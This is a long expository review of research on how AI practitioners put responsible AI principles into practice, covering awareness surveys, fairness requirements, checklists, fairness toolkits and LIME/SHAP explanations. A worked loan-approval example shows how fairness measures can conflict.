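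Job titles also explain less about familiarity with the principles than the paper's emphasis on roles suggests. Managers reported the most familiarity and security specialists among the least, but the differences between roles were not statistically significant, and familiarity varied more within roles than between them. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, only gender was still associated with familiarity, with women reporting more than men.

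*Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (de Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos, 2024) is based on interviews in June and July 2024 with 25 people on four AI projects at a large South American software company. Participants often talked about fairness, inclusiveness and reliability, and less about transparency and accountability. None mentioned privacy or security. They described balancing datasets so that no group dominated, bringing underrepresented people into design and testing, and correcting models after user feedback. One recalled that the company had paid for sign-language classes so that the team could understand the people it was designing for.

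The interview questions probably explain much of this result. The researchers didn't ask about responsible AI by name, which should have made participants less likely to recite the approved principles. But they did ask how participants identified bias and prevented discrimination, so fairness was bound to come up. They also used a language model, GPT-4 Omni, to extract relevant passages from the transcripts, then checked a random 20% of those passages. This check could catch misquoted passages but not relevant ones the model had missed. The study is therefore better evidence of what practitioners do about fairness than of whether they neglect privacy.

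Even when practitioners talked about fairness, their checks could be informal. One participant told de Morais Leça and colleagues that the team had never had a separate stage for checking the system for bias and relied on its general assessment of how the model behaved.

Privacy ranked first in all four ranking surveys that Deng and colleagues compared. Fairness and transparency also ranked high in the surveys by Jakesch and colleagues (2022) and Khan and colleagues (2023), but both ranked below reliability, safety, accountability and accessibility in the surveys by Pant and colleagues (2024) and Olson and colleagues (2025).

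The surveys differed in too many other ways to show that fairness has become less important to practitioners since 2023. Khan and colleagues included lawmakers as well as practitioners. Olson and colleagues found that members of marginalised groups report ethical concerns in software development more often, so a survey with more of them could produce a different ranking even if nobody had changed their mind.

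The wording of a question also affects the answers. Pant and colleagues asked 100 practitioners about their awareness of ethical principles, while Jakesch and colleagues studied which values people put first. An engineer who has had five years of GDPR training may know far more about privacy than about fairness and still consider fairness more important.

Jakesch and colleagues also compared practitioners with a representative sample of the US public and found that the public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy. So practitioners can rank a principle first and still give it less weight than the public does.

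### Has awareness grown?

Deng and colleagues conclude that awareness of responsible AI has grown. They define awareness as recognising that responsible AI exists and matters to the organisation, whether or not a person works on it. They distinguish this from knowledge, the skill to do the work, and from attitudes, how much people value responsible AI against goals such as speed or accuracy. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not connected fairness or explainability with their own work until researchers asked about it, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. In more recent studies, even people outside specialist roles could explain why fairness and explainability mattered.

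This change is plausible and hard to dismiss, given how many papers report it. But as public attention grows, practitioners could learn what to say to researchers without changing much else. Two studies compared answers over time more directly.

*Technical challenges and perception* (Oldfield, 2023) is weaker evidence than it first appears. It repeated a 2019 survey of 267 machine-learning practitioners about fairness. Oldfield ran the new survey in 2021, not in 2024 as Deng and colleagues report, so it doesn't cover the years in which awareness supposedly rose most. Oldfield advertised it to more than 2,000 people and received 21 replies. Half came from companies with fewer than 250 employees, whereas the 2019 survey had reached many more people at very large firms.

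In the newer survey, 45% of respondents said their team prioritized fairness, a larger share than in 2019, and Oldfield suggested that this could indicate a general trend. The 45% probably represents nine out of 20 people who answered the question. The sample wasn't random, and even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between about 23% and 68%. Oldfield ran no statistical tests.

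Other answers suggested the opposite. A smaller share of respondents than in 2019 said they considered fairness when collecting and selecting data, although more of them had control over that stage. About 30% had measures for monitoring fairness, roughly the same as before. When Oldfield asked why they prioritized fairness, 68.4% said they wanted to avoid breaking the law, 60% cited ethical responsibility, and 57.9% wanted to avoid a public relations disaster. The title of Oldfield's later blog post about the research, LSE's *The gap between AI practitioners and ethics is widening* (2023), is hard to reconcile with growing awareness.

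Some practitioners refused to take the survey because they feared that their employers would disapprove, but then agreed to take a second survey, about perceptions of AI in general, that included some of the same questions. What practitioners will tell researchers about fairness evidently depends on how researchers describe the study, which makes any comparison between two surveys less reliable.

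*Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) provides the better evidence, drawing on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the 26 people who took part both times saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue, regardless of their experience with responsible AI work. Because these were the same people, a change in participants can't explain the difference in what they said.

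However, the developers who agreed to a second interview may have cared more about the subject than those who dropped out, and all of them were three years further into their careers. OpenAI also released ChatGPT between the two rounds, which made AI a topic of daily news. The interviews support the claim that developers noticed ethics becoming more prominent around them, but they don't show how much this changed the systems those developers built.

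It is also unclear where awareness is highest. Deng and colleagues found it consistently higher in studies of European practitioners, who often traced it to EU regulation. In Baldwin and colleagues' survey, however, respondents from Europe were on average the least familiar with every principle except privacy, on which they matched North Americans. The link with location was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the survey doesn't show that Europeans know less, but it gives a reason to doubt that regulation raises awareness of all the principles equally. People who live under a detailed law may also judge their own knowledge more strictly.

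Developers can be more aware of ethical issues and still not know what to do. Vaast was mainly interested in moral ambivalence, the difficulty of choosing when there are reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action. A developer at the bank may be convinced that both privacy and fairness matter but be unsure whether to collect applicants' ethnicity. Collecting it would help the team check the model for discrimination, but the bank would then hold more sensitive data about every customer.

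## How do principles become requirements and design decisions?

A bank can tell its programmers to write software that approves a loan if the applicant's monthly income is at least three times the monthly repayment. A tester can check the cut-off for a $500 repayment with incomes of $1,499 and $1,500. If the bank instead tells its data scientists that the loan model must be fair, they don't yet know what to build, and the tester has nothing to check.

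First, someone has to choose which groups to compare. The bank might compare men with women and older applicants with younger ones, find no gap in either case, and still refuse young women unusually often. Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Checklist* that looking at each group separately can hide such harms. Someone also has to decide which harm matters, since a refusal can hurt a customer and so can a loan they can't repay. The team then needs a measure, such as the share of each group that the model approves, and a tolerance, because the figures for two groups almost never match exactly.

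After making those choices, the bank might write: "On records kept out of training, the model's approval rate for women who repaid must be within three percentage points of its approval rate for men who repaid." A tester can check this requirement, but a colleague could reasonably object that it ignores age, or that the records cover only people the bank has already accepted.

Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, give an example of a requirement that skips these choices. It calls for a loan system to treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Developers wouldn't know how to measure that fairness, and if they took the requirement literally, they couldn't let the model consider income.

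Conventional teams have a similar problem with requirements such as "the website must be fast", and solve it by setting a time limit. Engineers call these non-functional requirements, because they concern how well a system works rather than what it does. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI*, argue that responsible AI requirements have much in common with them, and that engineers already have well-studied methods for security, reliability and safety. Fairness is harder to specify, because people may want different measures of it that no single model can satisfy at once.

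### Interviews at an Australian research agency

Much of the detailed evidence about this process comes from 21 interviews conducted between February and April 2021 at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Lu and colleagues' analysis of the interviews is arranged by development phase, as is *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022). *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) is arranged by ethical principle. Since all three papers use the same interviews, their agreement doesn't count as independent confirmation.

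Ten of the interviewees worked mainly in computer science, six in health and biosecurity, and five on land and water. Twelve led teams or groups. Lu and colleagues believe the results generalise to most teams that develop AI systems. That seems optimistic because, although CSIRO serves outside clients, a scientist who forecasts grass yields faces different pressures than a product team at a bank does.

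The researchers gave each interviewee a summary of the Australian government's eight voluntary AI ethics principles, then asked about the three or four most relevant to their work. Reliability and safety came up in 19 interviews, transparency and explainability in 18, and privacy and security in 17. Fairness came up in only ten, and human-centred values in three. The low count for fairness may reflect the projects more than the interviewees' attitudes, because many of the systems made no decisions about people.

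| Phase | What the researchers found | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Overall process | Teams assessed ethical risk once and didn't return to it, although AI systems may keep learning. They also did much of the ethics work by hand. | One team went through its footage to make sure that no frame showed a person. |
| Requirements | Teams left ethical requirements out or wrote them as broad goals that nobody could verify. | A project to forecast grass yields had an environmental purpose but no stated benefit to check. |
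| Design | When principles conflicted, teams usually followed one and overrode the other. They gave little thought to the ethical effects of reusing models. | One team planned to retrain its whole pipeline on data from other environments. |
| Deployment and operation | Interviewees wanted to keep checking ethical requirements after release but had little guidance on how to do it. | A model built on ten-year-old data no longer reflects current disease risks. |

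Most of these problems could also occur in conventional software. For example, a privacy assessment that nobody repeats becomes outdated in any product that changes, though sooner in a system that learns from new data.

### Decisions before training starts

One major design decision, according to Sanderson and colleagues, is whether to use a model at all. An argument against using one is that the team may lose the ability to interpret the results. An interviewee pointed out that statisticians have traditionally used simpler models and cared about what each number in them meant. The bank could keep its income rule so that it can still interpret the results.

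There are also options in between. A model can provide suggestions while a person makes the decision, or staff can have a way to switch the model off. One interviewee described a clinical system that flagged high-risk patients, but clinicians could also send unflagged patients for review.

The principles were less useful for deciding whether a project should exist. Several interviewees said that the principles didn't indicate where people should and shouldn't use AI. One, discussing contested applications, said that everybody has a "comfort line" and that it has nothing to do with privacy or fairness.

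The next decision is what the model should predict. Suppose a customer misses two payments and later repays the whole loan. This customer counts as a failure if the bank trains its model to predict missed payments, but as a success if the model predicts full repayment. People with irregular incomes would probably do better under the second target. According to Deng and colleagues, earlier studies found that teams often neglected fairness at this stage, while studies from 2024 and 2025 found many teams considering it from the start.

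Then the team needs data it has the right to use. One CSIRO interviewee raised this early with potential customers because access to data was sometimes "the gatekeeper for continuing the project or not". Some clients let researchers work with their data only on the clients' own servers. Another interviewee chose data with no privacy concerns because sensitive data was so difficult to work with. Clients didn't always know the rules, and one team had to consult its privacy officer and warn the client about a possible problem with personal information.

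Training a model also raises the question of whether people who gave their data for another purpose have agreed to this use. One interviewee thought they had not, and said that anyone who wanted to use the data for something else should ask them again.

Finally, the team sets targets. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) found that teams had trouble choosing performance measures, deciding which people and demographic groups to focus on, and collecting the data to compare them. Teams also put customers ahead of marginalised groups for commercial reasons. For example, a bank that set its targets by listening to its customers would learn little about the people it had refused.

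### When principles conflict

Even a team that accepts every principle may be unable to satisfy them all. CSIRO interviewees often mentioned the conflict between accuracy and explainability. One said the team had sometimes chosen a slightly less accurate model because its predictions were easier to explain.

Protecting privacy can also reduce accuracy, since a model may learn less from records after a team has removed personal details or added random noise. It can hinder fairness testing too, as in the bank's dilemma over whether to record applicants' ethnicity.

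Fairness and reliability conflicted in some medical research. One interviewee explained that researchers may limit a dataset to one ethnic group because this makes a pattern easier to find, and learn only later whether it holds for other groups. By contrast, the interviewee thought a loan system had to work the same way for everybody. The right choice therefore depends on the system's intended use, which a general principle can't specify.

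Some of these conflicts have technical remedies. In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model while each keeps its own data. An interviewee who worked on genomics suggested this for research across countries. Teams in that field already split genetic data across machines to speed up analysis, so in this case distributing the data helped with both privacy and efficiency.

Where no such remedy existed, developers usually made the choice themselves, although Lu and colleagues think the people with a stake in the system should make the final decision. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) draws on earlier research to catalogue ten tensions and other interactions between principles. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways to settle such tensions and concludes that none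 would suit every organisation. It recommends that teams look for tensions early, decide how much weight to give each principle, and then justify and record the decision.

This is sensible advice, and it would at least make the bank's choice visible to people who might object. But the bank would still have to decide for itself how much accuracy to give up for a better explanation.

Recording technical choices is easier than recording who is responsible for them. One CSIRO team wrote down which algorithm and inputs it had chosen and how it had prepared the data. But interviewees disagreed about who should answer for the results. One said the creators of a technology are as responsible as the people who decide how to use it. Another said developers can't control whether a system still works in ten years and shouldn't care about that. The bank's records could list every input to its model without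 showing which manager accepted a less accurate model in exchange for clearer explanations.

### Reusable patterns

Lu and colleagues responded to the interviews by proposing a set of patterns, which in software engineering are reusable solutions to recurring problems. For each pattern, they describe who would use it and at what stage, which principles it supports, its benefits and drawbacks, and where something similar already exists. Some patterns change how a team works, and others add something to the product.

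| Pattern | What the bank might do | Drawback listed by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable ethical requirements | State the largest gap in approval rates it will accept | Hard to use for intangible requirements |
| Decision mode switcher | Let loan officers override the model or turn it off | More development work |
| Federated learning | Train a model with other banks without pooling customer records | Possible sampling bias and weaker performance |
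| System-level simulation | Run the whole lending system on invented applicants before launch | Only as good as the simulation, and adds cost |
| Audit black box | Keep a record that investigators can use to reconstruct decisions | Weaker performance and more development work |

The patterns are more useful to an engineer than a list of principles, because each describes something to build or do. Several, such as emergency stops and audit records, come from conventional engineering. Lu and colleagues compiled the patterns from the interviews, earlier research and existing practice, and rated most of them highly applicable. Those ratings are expert judgement and don't show that teams using the patterns build better systems.

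### What happens to fairness requirements

Boufaied and colleagues followed a single principle through development. They interviewed 26 people, recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, who had worked in 23 countries between them and had about four and a half years of experience on average. Nine had titles such as AI researcher, research fellow or professor, so the sample is only partly industrial. It also has too few people from any one country to compare countries.

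Participants didn't share a definition of fairness. Some meant balanced data, others a model that doesn't discriminate, and others ethical conduct in general. One wrongly said that a model for a Covid-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. A model can be that accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group. Boufaied and colleagues conclude that most participants had an implicit understanding of fairness, but some of that understanding may have come from the interview. One participant began by saying, "first time I hear about fairness", and gave a fuller answer after discussion and guidance from the interviewer.

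Researchers confuse the terms too. Boufaied and colleagues first use "statistical parity" and "demographic parity" as names for the same measure, but later describe them as separate measures that a model is unlikely to satisfy together.

Some participants turned concerns into specific requirements. A data science manager said they discussed fairness in regular planning meetings, broke results down by gender, age and region, and recorded everything in Jira, which software teams use to track tasks. A chatbot developer submitted the same query as if from a Christian and then from a Muslim, and checked whether the answers matched.

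Much of the other work that participants called fairness was ordinary data preparation. They removed outliers, cleaned records and balanced categories, including in remote sensing projects, where the categories may not be groups of people. One participant's fairness concern was that a model couldn't handle customers with incomes above $10 million because the data contained so few of them. Like the correction of old loan records, much of this work is needed because the models learn from data.

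Fairness requirements often weren't written down. Boufaied and colleagues cite six participants whose organisations didn't document them, one of whom said that everything went through internal meetings. An unwritten requirement is easy to drop. The data science manager said that "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement, it would be deprioritized". Another participant put features first and called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

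Boufaied and colleagues report that most participants left fairness out when weighing it against performance, usability and deadlines, but they name only ten such participants and elsewhere list two of them as treating fairness as negotiable. Another of the ten, a software engineer in banking, put usability ahead of fairness but fairness ahead of new features. Other participants said they would extend a deadline to deal with a fairness problem. The interviews show that teams sometimes drop fairness, and suggest that a team is more likely to keep it if somebody has written it into the product's requirements.

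### Checklists that people can use

A checklist can turn a broad principle into tasks. Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020). They held 14 interviews while drafting the checklist, which covered six stages, from planning a system to updating it after launch. In workshops, 38 participants then marked which items would be easy or difficult for their teams and suggested changes.

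Most earlier AI ethics checklists consisted of yes-or-no questions. Madaio and colleagues object that this makes a complicated decision look like simple compliance. For example, if a checklist asked whether a bank had a process for assessing risk, the bank could truthfully tick "yes" even if the process was one short meeting.

Madaio and colleagues also looked at how checklists worked in other fields. Airline pilots skipped items that seemed redundant and missed critical actions as a result, and surgeons at first refused to use checklists. The researchers think structural engineering may be a better model for AI. Structural engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance.

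The items in their own checklist are therefore mostly prompts for discussion and work. A team considers who the system could benefit or harm, tests it with different kinds of people, and revises it if problems appear. If the team can't fix a problem, it records why and considers stopping. Participants thought such a checklist could give official standing to work that had depended on a few committed people, but only if it fitted how their teams already worked and the company's culture supported it.

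A general checklist still needs adapting to each system. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines how 13 practitioners from seven organisations would adapt one to their own systems. Only three of them had used the checklist before. For a bank's lending model, an item about the people a system affects might become a list of refused applicants, joint borrowers and the loan officers who have to explain the model's decisions.

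Madaio and colleagues found that adapting the checklist took its own planning and negotiation, which employers tended not to recognise as responsible AI work. Adapting it could help a team agree on what it meant by fairness, but it also raised disputes about who owned the process. Careless adaptation can also omit relevant sections. In an earlier case they describe, a team edited a form to document one dataset, then reused the edited version for a second dataset and left out sections that turned out to matter.

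### Box-ticking

Teams can end up treating any form as a box to tick. In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), seven interviewees said that practitioners often have no incentive to discuss the questions a checklist raises. Deng and colleagues also report that many practitioners feared a lack of time and staff could reduce their own processes to box-ticking.

Making a checklist mandatory only partly helps turn principles into design decisions, because a team facing a deadline can complete it without changing the product. If the checklist is voluntary, the teams most likely to use it are those that already care about responsible development. An item such as "consider stopping" has little effect unless someone at the company is willing to stop the project.

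Impact assessments have the same weakness. These reports describe whom a system could affect, what could go wrong and what the team will do about it. To make the reports more useful, Bogucka and colleagues designed a template with the people who would complete and review it (*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, 2024). They interviewed two compliance experts, then held design sessions with 14 AI practitioners and six more compliance experts.

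Deng and colleagues tested the template by filling it in for a real use of an AI system from a large technology company, partly by collecting answers from practitioners and having compliance experts review them. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then compared the finished report with a generic one. They reportedly praised the new template for matching the requirements of the EU's AI Act while fitting existing development work. This is good evidence that the template is usable, but the participants judged a completed report, so the study can't show whether a busy team would fill one in thoughtfully or change its system as a result.

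### Why so much guidance is too abstract

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 papers, and more than 100 of them, both early and recent, report that responsible AI guidance and tools are too abstract for practitioners to apply to development work. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, organisations still had difficulty using guidelines from large technology companies, mainly because the guidelines didn't correspond to particular stages of development.

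Tools can be too general even when they are technically precise. Deng and colleagues found that many tools focus on a model's outputs and help little with earlier work, such as framing the problem or labelling data. Practitioners in healthcare wanted tools that accounted for clinical guidelines, while those in finance had to work with legal definitions of discrimination and limits on collecting demographic data.

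Only 19 of the papers proposed something designed for a particular stage, field or type of product (the list of 19 includes one paper twice). Practitioners helped design many of these. In one 2024 project, researchers worked with ten industry practitioners on Farsight, a tool that helps people identify possible harms while prototyping with a language model. Deng and colleagues conclude that tools developed this way fit real work more closely and can help technical and non-technical staff agree faster.

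Most of the tools deal with a particular stage of development, and few are yet designed for particular industries or products. But a template tailored to one company's approval process may need considerable changes before another company can use it. Some abstraction is also hard to avoid, because someone writing a general guide can tell a bank to choose a tolerance for differences between groups but can't know whether three percentage points is acceptable for that bank's customers.

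## How do teams test a model for fairness and explain its outputs?

A unit test of conventional code checks for one right answer, but a team can't judge whether the loan model works from its decision on a single applicant. Every useful model refuses some people who would have repaid, so the team has to count these mistakes over many records and decide how many it will accept. To test for fairness, the team counts them separately for each group of applicants.

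### One model, several verdicts

Suppose the bank tests its model on the records of 1,000 past borrowers that it kept out of training. Half the borrowers are in group A and half are in group B. The groups might be men and women, or two ethnic groups. In group A, 300 people repaid. The model would have approved 240 of them, along with 40 of the 200 who didn't repay. In group B, 200 people repaid. The model would have approved 160 of them, along with 60 of the 300 who didn't repay.

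| Measure | What it compares between groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that were right | 80% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rate among people who repaid | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | The same, plus the approval rate among people who didn't repay | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate among everyone | 56% | 44% |
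| Predictive parity | Share of approved people who repaid | 86% | 73% |

The model is equally accurate for both groups and satisfies equal opportunity, so it would meet the bank's requirement of a gap of no more than three percentage points among people who repaid. It also satisfies the stricter standard of equalised odds. But it fails demographic parity (also called statistical parity), which compares the share of each group that gets a loan, regardless of repayment.

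Testers often express that gap as a disparate impact ratio, the lower approval rate divided by the higher one. Here the ratio is 44 divided by 56, or 0.79. That is just below the four-fifths benchmark, a rule of thumb from US hiring guidance that treats a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

These results conflict because the groups repay at different rates. A group's overall approval rate is the share who repay times their approval rate, plus the share who don't repay times theirs. For group A that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and for group B it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If the model approves repayers at the same rate in both groups, does the same for non-repayers, and approves repayers more often than non-repayers, the group with the larger share of repayers will have a higher approval rate, no matter how good the code is.

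The bank could reach demographic parity by approving 60 more people in group B. But only 40 of the people it refused in that group would have repaid, so at least 20 of the new borrowers would default. If the 60 included all 40, the bank would approve every repayer in group B but only 80% of those in group A, which violates equal opportunity. To keep the approval rate for repayers at 80% in both groups, it would have to give all 60 loans to people who won't repay.

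Software can calculate every figure in the table, but a person has to choose which one matters. Someone who favors equal opportunity could argue that a loan people can't repay leaves them worse off. Someone who favors demographic parity could reply that group B may repay less often because of lower pay or more expensive loans in the past, and that a bank that accepts this repayment gap as given will help prolong it.

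The same problem arises outside lending. Boufaied and colleagues mention COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. If its developers made a prediction of reoffending equally reliable for Black and white defendants, they could not also equalise the two groups' error rates. Boufaied and colleagues also describe individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people. That avoids comparing groups, but the bank would have to decide what makes two applicants similar.

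Even the matching figures of 80% are subject to sampling error, which unit tests don't have. With 300 repayers in one group and 200 in the other, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about seven percentage points. The bank would need roughly 1,400 repayers in each group to measure the gap to within three points.

### Waiting for complaints

Few teams had chosen a fairness measure when researchers first asked. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. They sought interviewees partly from teams whose products had been in the news for bias, so the interviewees were probably more motivated than most. Oldfield later repeated the survey, which was published in 2019.

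The survey showed many questions only to people whose earlier answers made those questions relevant. About 70 people rated statements about how their teams tested for fairness. Of these, 23% said it was at least "very" accurate that their team had fairness measures, and 20% said the same about having automated fairness tests.

Interviewees said they looked for security risks in advance but dealt with fairness after customers complained. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online." Security is a familiar part of conventional development, and these companies already knew how to look for problems before a release, so the technology doesn't fully explain why they waited to address fairness.

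Among respondents who were asked, 49% said their team had found a possible fairness problem. Of the rest, 80% suspected there might be problems they hadn't detected. Just over half of respondents said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies.

One difficulty was knowing which groups to compare. A technical director said that people usually start with gender and ethnicity, but a team testing essay-grading software might need to compare native speakers with everyone else. A team can also lack the knowledge to correct a problem it has found. One image-captioning system often misidentified celebrities from certain countries. A developer on the team said that nobody there knew what all these people looked like, so they couldn't easily choose the right photographs to add.

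Teams that tried to fix a problem most often collected more data (73%), but they had little idea how much they needed. One developer waited two weeks to learn whether each attempt had worked. Sometimes it was easier to change the product around the model. When an image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, its team replaced both words with "healthcare professional". This removed the visible error but left the model unchanged, and it made the captions less informative for everyone.

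### Testing without demographic data

The bank can calculate the figures in the table only if it knows which group each borrower belongs to, and many teams don't know this about their users. Holstein and colleagues found that privacy law and school policies usually prevented companies with products for American schools from collecting pupils' demographic details. Of the respondents who were asked, 70% said that tools for testing fairness without individual demographic data would be at least "very" useful.

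Some teams tried using demographic figures for a whole school or region instead, but soon gave up for lack of time and staff. These figures can also mislead. One interviewee noted that a team may know a school's make-up but not that only its gifted pupils use the product.

Another team, working on automated hiring, built a model called the "SETHtimator" to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team decided not to use it, partly because it was unreliable. If the bank guessed group membership this way, a gap in approval rates could come from the loan model or from the guesses, so the bank would need to test the guessing model too.

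Researchers have proposed encryption that would let a company use demographic data only for testing. Interviewees thought it would be harder to persuade customers and policymakers that the benefits outweighed the risk of a leak.

### What fairness toolkits do

A fairness toolkit is a free code library for calculating measures like those in the table and reducing the gaps they show. Two of the best known are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), which has more than 70 measures.

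Toolkits reduce gaps at one of three points. Before training, the bank could give some of its old records more weight. During training, it could penalise the model for differences between groups. After training, it could set a lower cut-off for group B. But it would then treat two applicants with the same score differently because of their group, which may itself be discrimination.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 practitioners use a toolkit for the first time. The practitioners, who had all encountered fairness problems at work, built a model to identify which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring, then explored Fairlearn and AIF360 while thinking aloud.

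Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and most of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring attributes such as sex or address. None of those who did this considered whether other data might reveal the same information. If the bank deleted sex from its loan records, the model could still learn from years in the current job, which may be lower for women who took time off to raise children. The bank would also lose the data it needs to compare approval rates between men and women.

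Some participants also changed the problem to fit the software. Of the seven who had planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's final grade, five switched to sorting pupils into categories after seeing that the toolkits supported this better. Most copied code directly from the toolkits' examples, and only one thought through what the choice of measure or sensitive attribute might mean.

They had only about half an hour with the toolkits, which would encourage shortcuts. But several said they would do the same at work, and 14 of 24 people in an accompanying survey said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem. Programmers normally copy example code when they learn a new library, but with a fairness toolkit this can also mean adopting someone else's decision about what is fair.

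### Does a toolkit improve people's judgement?

Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners for *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* to compare people with different amounts of experience. The ten with no practical experience of fairness methods planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, received a tutorial on Fairlearn or AIF360, and then worked on a similar problem.

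Before the tutorial, participants didn't naturally think about fairness. Afterwards, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair and how to balance fairness against accuracy. The interview itself may have caused part of the change, since some participants said the researchers' questions had helped them more than the toolkit had.

Many participants also trusted the toolkits too readily. They applied every available measure without asking what it meant, or accepted a model once an arbitrarily chosen figure looked good enough. One participant said, "Fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox." Six of the ten novices trusted the toolkits too readily, as did four of the nine people with some experience and two of the 11 most experienced. This decline with experience is plausible, though the groups are small and their members differed in other ways.

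How people had learned about fairness also seemed to affect how they chose measures. All ten participants who had worked more closely with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the case, but half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every measure without considering what it meant. Balayn and colleagues found no sign that toolkits affected how much people thought about harms beyond unequal outputs, for example by asking whether a hospital should use the model at all.

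### Why people use toolkits

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 181 people through Prolific to find out what leads people to adopt fairness toolkits. The study prioritized people who already knew about these toolkits, so its results don't show how common they are in the industry.

The researchers estimated how strongly factors predicted both people's intention to use a toolkit and how often they used one. The coefficients below show how far the outcome rises, in standard deviations, when a factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

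| Factor | Intention to use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the toolkit will be useful | 0.47 | Not tested directly |
| Habit | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Intention to use | – | 0.16 |
| Support and resources from the organisation | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) |

The 0.54 figure may be a misprint, because the other statistics in the same row imply about 0.45. Habit would still be the strongest predictor of use at 0.45, which is unsurprising because people who say they use a tool out of habit will usually also say they use it often.

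This survey is weak evidence that fairness testing has become habitual for some developers, or that this happens especially where employers support it, although Deng and colleagues cite it for both claims in their 2026 review. Voria and colleagues measured habit only once, so they couldn't show that it had grown, and they found no significant effect of organisational support. The result for actual use wasn't far from the usual threshold for significance, so support could still have a small effect.

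### How LIME and SHAP explain an output

Fairness measures describe groups and don't explain why a particular applicant was refused. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed to a single output. Neither requires access to the model's internals.

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying and the bank requires 60%. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many randomly altered copies of the application, some with a little more income and others with a little less debt. It records the model's estimate for each copy, then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies most like the original. The formula might add two percentage points for every extra $1,000 of income and subtract three for every extra $1,000 of debt. These figures are the explanation, and they apply only to applications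 much like this one. Another set of random copies could produce slightly different figures.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. If the model's average estimate is 70% and its estimate for one customer is 50%, SHAP works out how much each input contributed to the drop. It reveals the customer's inputs one at a time. For the inputs still hidden, it typically fills in values from other customers and averages the results.

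An input's effect can depend on which other inputs the model already has, so SHAP averages that effect over every possible order of adding the inputs. Suppose the only inputs are an applicant's income and debt. The model's estimate is 60% given only the income and 65% given only the debt.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | −10 points (70% to 60%) | −10 points (60% to 50%) |
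| Debt first, then income | −15 points (65% to 50%) | −5 points (70% to 65%) |
| Average | −12.5 points | −7.5 points |

The two averages add up to exactly the 20-point difference between this applicant and the average. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so in practice the software uses shortcuts or estimates.

An engineer can use these figures to find out what the model relies on. One practitioner interviewed by Boufaied and colleagues used LIME and SHAP to see which attributes influenced a model's decisions. But the figures don't show applicants how much more income they would need for approval, or whether the refusal was fair. If the model uses years in the current job as a stand-in for sex, the explanation will list years in the current job but won't show the connection to sex.

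### When explanations mislead

People can also misread a correct explanation. According to Deng and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists who trusted charts from explanation tools too much, without fully understanding them, and then found reasons to excuse the model's suspicious behaviour.

This could happen at the bank. Suppose some old records have no age, and a programmer filled the gaps with 40. If customers with missing ages also happened to repay reliably, a chart could accurately show that the model raises an applicant's score for being exactly 40. A careful data scientist would suspect the data, but someone who trusted the chart might decide that people settle down financially at 40 and leave the error in place.

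Practitioners have become more organised about producing explanations. In an earlier study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 people with experience in explainable AI and found that they often had to invent their own methods. The German practitioners whom Habiba and colleagues (2025) studied described formal explainability requirements from regulation, clients, company risk management and internal ethics policies. Practitioners also adapted LIME and SHAP to emphasise the inputs and outputs that mattered most to the people reading the explanations.

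Deng and colleagues also list the German study among recent work that found practitioners misreading explanations or trusting them too much. A company can therefore have a formal requirement to explain its model even though its employees misunderstand the explanations. Misunderstanding may be more likely when engineers pass their charts to managers or compliance staff, since many studies report that technical staff have little training in presenting these results to others.

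### Has testing become routine?

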